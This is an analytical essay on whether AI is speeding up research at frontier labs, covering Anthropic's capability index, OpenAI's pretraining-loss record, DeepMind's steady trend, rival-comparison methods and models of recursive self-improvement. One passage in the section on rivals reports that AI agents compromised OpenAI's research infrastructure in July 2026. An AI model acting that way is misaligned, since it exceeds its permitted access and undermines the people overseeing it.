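### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic's progress may have sped up with Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Mythos was a further jump above the faster trend that had begun in 2024. Todd thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Another possible explanation is that Mythos is much larger than earlier Claude models, as its roughly five times higher price suggests. Anthropic had also been behind on Epoch's index, so it had room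 to catch up.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff later got a much closer look by working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included scores for released and unreleased models.

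METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the other method understates Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Both explanations concern how well the scores measure Anthropic's progress, not where that progress came from.

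AECI measures capability, so its growth includes the effect of larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined this effect and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If that is right, the residual has sped up by more than the index. Suppose a lab's effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, 4-fold from compute and 3-fold from better methods. If the logarithmic growth rate doubles, effective compute grows 144-fold a year. With compute still growing 4-fold, methods must improve 36-fold, so the residual's logarithmic growth rate is 3.3 times what it was.

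Hires and outside ideas are harder to rule out as causes of faster progress, because headcount and compute data would not show whether a new training method came from Anthropic's existing staff, a recent hire or a competitor's paper.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and all other causes, including hires, outside ideas and new training techniques that people invented, would account for 0.2. METR thinks non-AI factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Some of the 0.8 could also come from research at other labs, if AI sped up that research and some of the resulting ideas reached Anthropic.

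Nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 gives this some support. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. If reasoning training had doubled the pace of progress and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original rate. Instead, each lab sped up once, by about a factor of two. This is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but it doesn't refute it, since two speed-ups of similar size can have different causes.

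The shape of the acceleration is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A single cause, such as a much larger model, would explain a jump more easily than a lasting change in pace. But a jump alone doesn't fit the data, so there was probably some lasting change as well.

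METR saw evidence that the public has not, and most of the best evidence remains redacted. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also quite uncertain about what it means.

Outside review made Anthropic's account of itself more precise. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but estimated the gain at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they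 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has published a different kind of record. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures its errors. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes this measure, also called log-perplexity, for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Its definition is:

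log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model would get these scores if it always gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

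Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

The factor of seven isn't a residual, because the record doesn't include the models' training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training operations on the horizontal axis. An analyst would also need to know how loss responds to compute. Suppose that loss follows this curve:

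loss = floor + constant × (effective compute)^(−0.093)

The exponent is the one that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for small Transformers, and the floor is the error that no model could avoid. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a year at the new rate lowers it to 0.744, which requires about 8 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero and about 56 times as much if it is 0.4. A year at the old rate requires only 1.3 and 1.6 times as much, respectively. These numbers are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from much smaller models and different text. Even with the right curve, the result would combine the effects of larger training runs and better methods.

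Much of the change may come from compute and earlier research. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before succeeding with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI then trained larger models in quick succession, using compute it had been unable to exploit earlier. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

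gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat. It would badly distort the timing of a residual. If a lab accumulates improvements of 0.4 a year for two years and puts them all into one model, its residual is zero in the first year and 0.8 in the second. An analyst would see a burst of research productivity where there had been steady work. Two years of methods borrowed from other labs would arrive in the same burst.

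The long plateau in loss before 2026 fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also have made the old trend look flatter than it was. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens under the old system and 900 under the new one. If a model predicts the whole passage equally well under both, the same total error is divided among fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress in 2024 and exaggerate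 the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement alone explains the bend, but acknowledges that the test set is small.

The test text also comes from OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code will probably predict such text better, even if the lab's methods haven't improved for other subjects. Raschka lists how much code to include among the unglamorous decisions behind better pretraining.

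Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The clearest example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A loss-based measure of OpenAI's methods would show almost no progress between the two models.

In 2026 the two kinds of measure disagreed in the other direction. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. Until someone explains the gap, a residual based on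 loss could show a lab's research speeding up in a year when one based on capability does not.

Kaplan published Anthropic's record in December, so the same kind of measure is now available for two labs. Loss falls over time at both. The levels aren't directly comparable if the labs use different test text or divide it into tokens differently. A fair comparison would measure loss per character, instead of per token, on the same text at both labs. The text would also have to be new to both labs' models, which rules out most public text.

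Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As with OpenAI's curve, though, falling loss at Anthropic could come from larger training runs or better methods, and those methods could be Anthropic's own or borrowed.

### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

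A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI assistance is keeping progress steady. The lab may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in the interview than the data justified.

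A trend can also stay steady while the source of ideas changes. Suppose a lab's own research adds 0.3 a year and outside research adds 0.2. AI tools then raise the lab's contribution to 0.4, while greater secrecy at other labs cuts the outside contribution to 0.1. The residual is still 0.5, although the lab's own research now contributes a third more. DeepMind's explanation of Argon's score separates out compute for one model, but a capability index can't show whether the rest of the trend includes such a shift.

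OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI inference a day at public prices. The research organisation gets 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for each day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown.

These measures track activity, so they can't replace a residual. A threefold increase in agents' working time could produce much less than a threefold increase in useful ideas, especially if researchers still have to wait for experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures. An agent could also spend a day reproducing a method from a rival's paper, which would count as more research activity at OpenAI but not as a new idea.

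### Rivals as a control group

The obvious way to separate a lab's own improvement from changes that affect every lab is to compare that lab with its rivals. Economists call this difference-in-differences. They calculate how much one company's growth changed and subtract the change in growth at similar companies. If better chips or new public software helped all labs equally, the subtraction would remove their effect.

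The method assumes that what happens at one lab doesn't affect the others. In the basic two-lab example, each lab absorbs half of the other's research. Suppose the leader's own research doubles and the follower's stays at 0.2.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's own research | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Leader's residual | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Follower's residual | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
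| Gap between residuals | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gap grows by 0.2, but the true change is 0.4. Leakage to the follower hides half of it. More generally:

change in gap = (1 − share absorbed) × change in leader's own research

An analyst who knew the share could divide 0.2 by one half and get the right answer, but the share is usually unknown. If the follower absorbed four-fifths of the leader's research, the gap would grow by only 0.08.

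In this example the analyst would have done better without a control group, because the leader's residual rises by exactly the true figure, 0.4, when nothing else changes. If a common improvement also adds 0.1 to both residuals, the leader's residual rises by 0.5 and the gap still rises by 0.2. The true figure lies between these two estimates, so the analyst could report them as a range. The range is valid if the common change was an improvement, the follower's own research stayed constant and nothing changed the amount that either lab absorbs.

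In AI, the follower's own research is unlikely to stay constant, because the leading labs all use AI tools. If the follower's own research also doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, the residuals become 1.0 and 0.8, and the gap rises by only 0.1. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has this problem, because OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. A small difference between the labs could mean that AI tools do little, or that they help both labs a lot.

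The result also depends on when the analyst compares the labs. If ideas take a year to reach the follower, it gains nothing from the leader's speed-up in the first year, so the gap rises by the full 0.4. Leakage hides half of the change only in the second year. A comparison soon after the speed-up would therefore be more accurate, but labs release only a few major models a year, so a short period contains little data and a lucky benchmark score can change the result.

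Waiting longer makes a comparison of growth rates less informative in the model where the follower closes half of its gap in methods each year. The follower eventually improves as fast as the leader, so the comparison shows no effect. A comparison of levels would still show one. If the leader's own research doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and the follower's remains 0.2, the follower's long-run distance from the leader rises from 0.4 to 1.2. The leader borrows nothing in this model, so that distance comes entirely from its faster research.

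A control group can cause the opposite error when a lab is catching up. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted reasoning training late, OpenAI would have no new speed-up in late 2025. An analyst using OpenAI as a control would then credit Anthropic's whole acceleration to something new at Anthropic, even though Anthropic would have been adopting a method its rival already used. DeepMind's steady index has the same limitation as a control. It makes a sudden industry-wide change less likely, but a lab could pull away from DeepMind's trend either by inventing something or by catching up.

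An interruption at one lab could provide a better test, because researchers could look for a slowdown at the labs that borrow from it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the decline. The July pause was also short, so any effect on rivals would probably be too small to detect.

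### Which unit models of self-improvement describe

The labs' records matter most to people who want to know whether AI research will become self-reinforcing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* provides a model for this question. Its equations have one variable each for algorithmic efficiency, research labour and training compute, with no index to distinguish labs and no term for ideas that pass between them. The "direct spillover" in its main equations is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of later ones.

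A reader could therefore apply the model to the whole field or to one company. The paper allows both for economic output, which can be a country's income or one AI firm's revenue. For algorithmic efficiency, the choice changes what counts as self-improvement. The paper defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can produce without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. For a single lab, rivals' research is another outside input. So a lab that speeds up only because its rivals do isn't improving itself in this sense, although the industry might be.

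The paper's condition for such an acceleration is:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. The paper takes both to be about threefold a year, so the return is 1. It measures capability in points on Epoch's index and estimates the last term at 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

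For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in the Mythos system card that Claude made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or about 9% a point. In the paper's view, the fourfold estimate is too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower still, but the effect of each point has been increasing.

The calculation combines a threefold growth in efficiency, taken from many developers' models, with a fourfold gain in productivity, taken from one company's staff. Suppose half of a lab's efficiency growth, in logarithms, comes from outside the lab. As a rough correction, the return to its own research falls from 1 to 0.5, and the lab needs a 31% gain per point to accelerate alone. If every lab's research became more productive at the same time, a 15% gain per point could still be enough for the industry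 to accelerate.

Two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the calibration as a very loose first draft in a note for METR. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A similar problem affects Davidson's argument from METR's assessment. In Davidson's version of the loop, more capable AI provides more research labour, this increases total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable AI. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must now believe that at least one of these links is stronger than they thought, and that people who doubt AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected.

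Davidson's inference follows if the loop is closed, as it nearly is for the whole industry. A single lab, however, may have sped up because more ideas came in from outside. In the two-lab example, the follower's residual rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when the leader's research doubles, although none of the follower's own links has changed. The inference is therefore safer for a lab at the frontier than for one that is catching up, and Anthropic was behind OpenAI for part of the period METR studied.

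The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up a single lab's research. All the update's contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot.

Using one lab makes sense here because the forecast concerns the first AI of this kind, not the average lab's. Unlike a residual, an estimate of how much AI helps a lab's researchers might avoid counting borrowed ideas. But checking that estimate against the lab's capability scores requires first removing the effects of compute, hires and outside ideas. A forecast that extends the lab's recent pace also assumes that these inputs will keep growing as before, including research at rivals that are becoming more secretive.

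### What labs could publish

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists facts that labs could measure and share. The most important unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs; how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and AI inference; and how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces. The list also includes the training compute of models since 2024 and staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers.

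Some of the missing facts would require experiments. For example, a lab could randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets to measure how well one substitutes for the other. As a much cheaper alternative, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Labs have begun to publish relevant figures, but not always in a useful form. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would barely affect an account of research inputs, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change it substantially.

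Davidson also calls on companies to publish data on algorithmic progress. Because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, labs should report the scale at which they measured each figure.

All of this would make labs' residuals more accurate, but it would not show whose research produced them. Even the share of advances that AI produces would include some based on outside ideas, because an AI agent can adapt a published idea or develop a new one.

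To fill that gap, labs could keep dated logs of where each idea they adopt came from, as the NanoGPT contest's records make possible for a small model. Each entry would give the idea's source, the date work began, who did the work and how much compute the idea saved at a stated scale. An invented log for the leader, after its own research has doubled, might contain three entries:

| Method | Source of the idea | Who did the work | Gain in log efficiency |
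|---|---|---|---|
| New training schedule | The lab | Staff | 0.35 |
| Better data filter | The lab | AI agents | 0.45 |
| More efficient attention | A rival's paper | AI agents | 0.10 |

The lab's own research accounts for 0.80 of the 0.90 residual, and the other 0.10 came from outside. AI agents did the work behind 0.55 of the residual, or 61%, but 0.10 of that came from adapting a rival's method. If a lab reported only the 61%, readers couldn't tell how much of it was new.

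The lab should log methods that new employees bring from former employers separately from its own earlier research. If it trains on another model's outputs, it should log that separately too, with an estimate of the compute saved. The log should also include failed experiments, which the NanoGPT records leave out. Because the gains from separate methods overlap, the lab should occasionally measure the combined effect of all the borrowed methods.

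Researchers might give themselves too much credit in such a log. The dates would help a reviewer check, for example, whether work on a supposedly original method began before or after a rival published something similar. The dates wouldn't settle every case, because staff may have heard about the rival's method before publication or may not remember where they first came across it.

Labs are unlikely to publish full logs, which would reveal their most valuable methods. Pachocki acknowledges that even OpenAI's loss figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands. But a lab could publish yearly totals for each source and let an outside evaluator check them against the full log. Totals from several labs would be especially useful if they were broken down by the lab each idea came from. In the two-lab example, the leader would report 0.8 of its own research and the follower would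 report 0.4 from the leader. An analyst could then calculate that the follower absorbs half of the leader's research, and use that share to correct the comparison between them.
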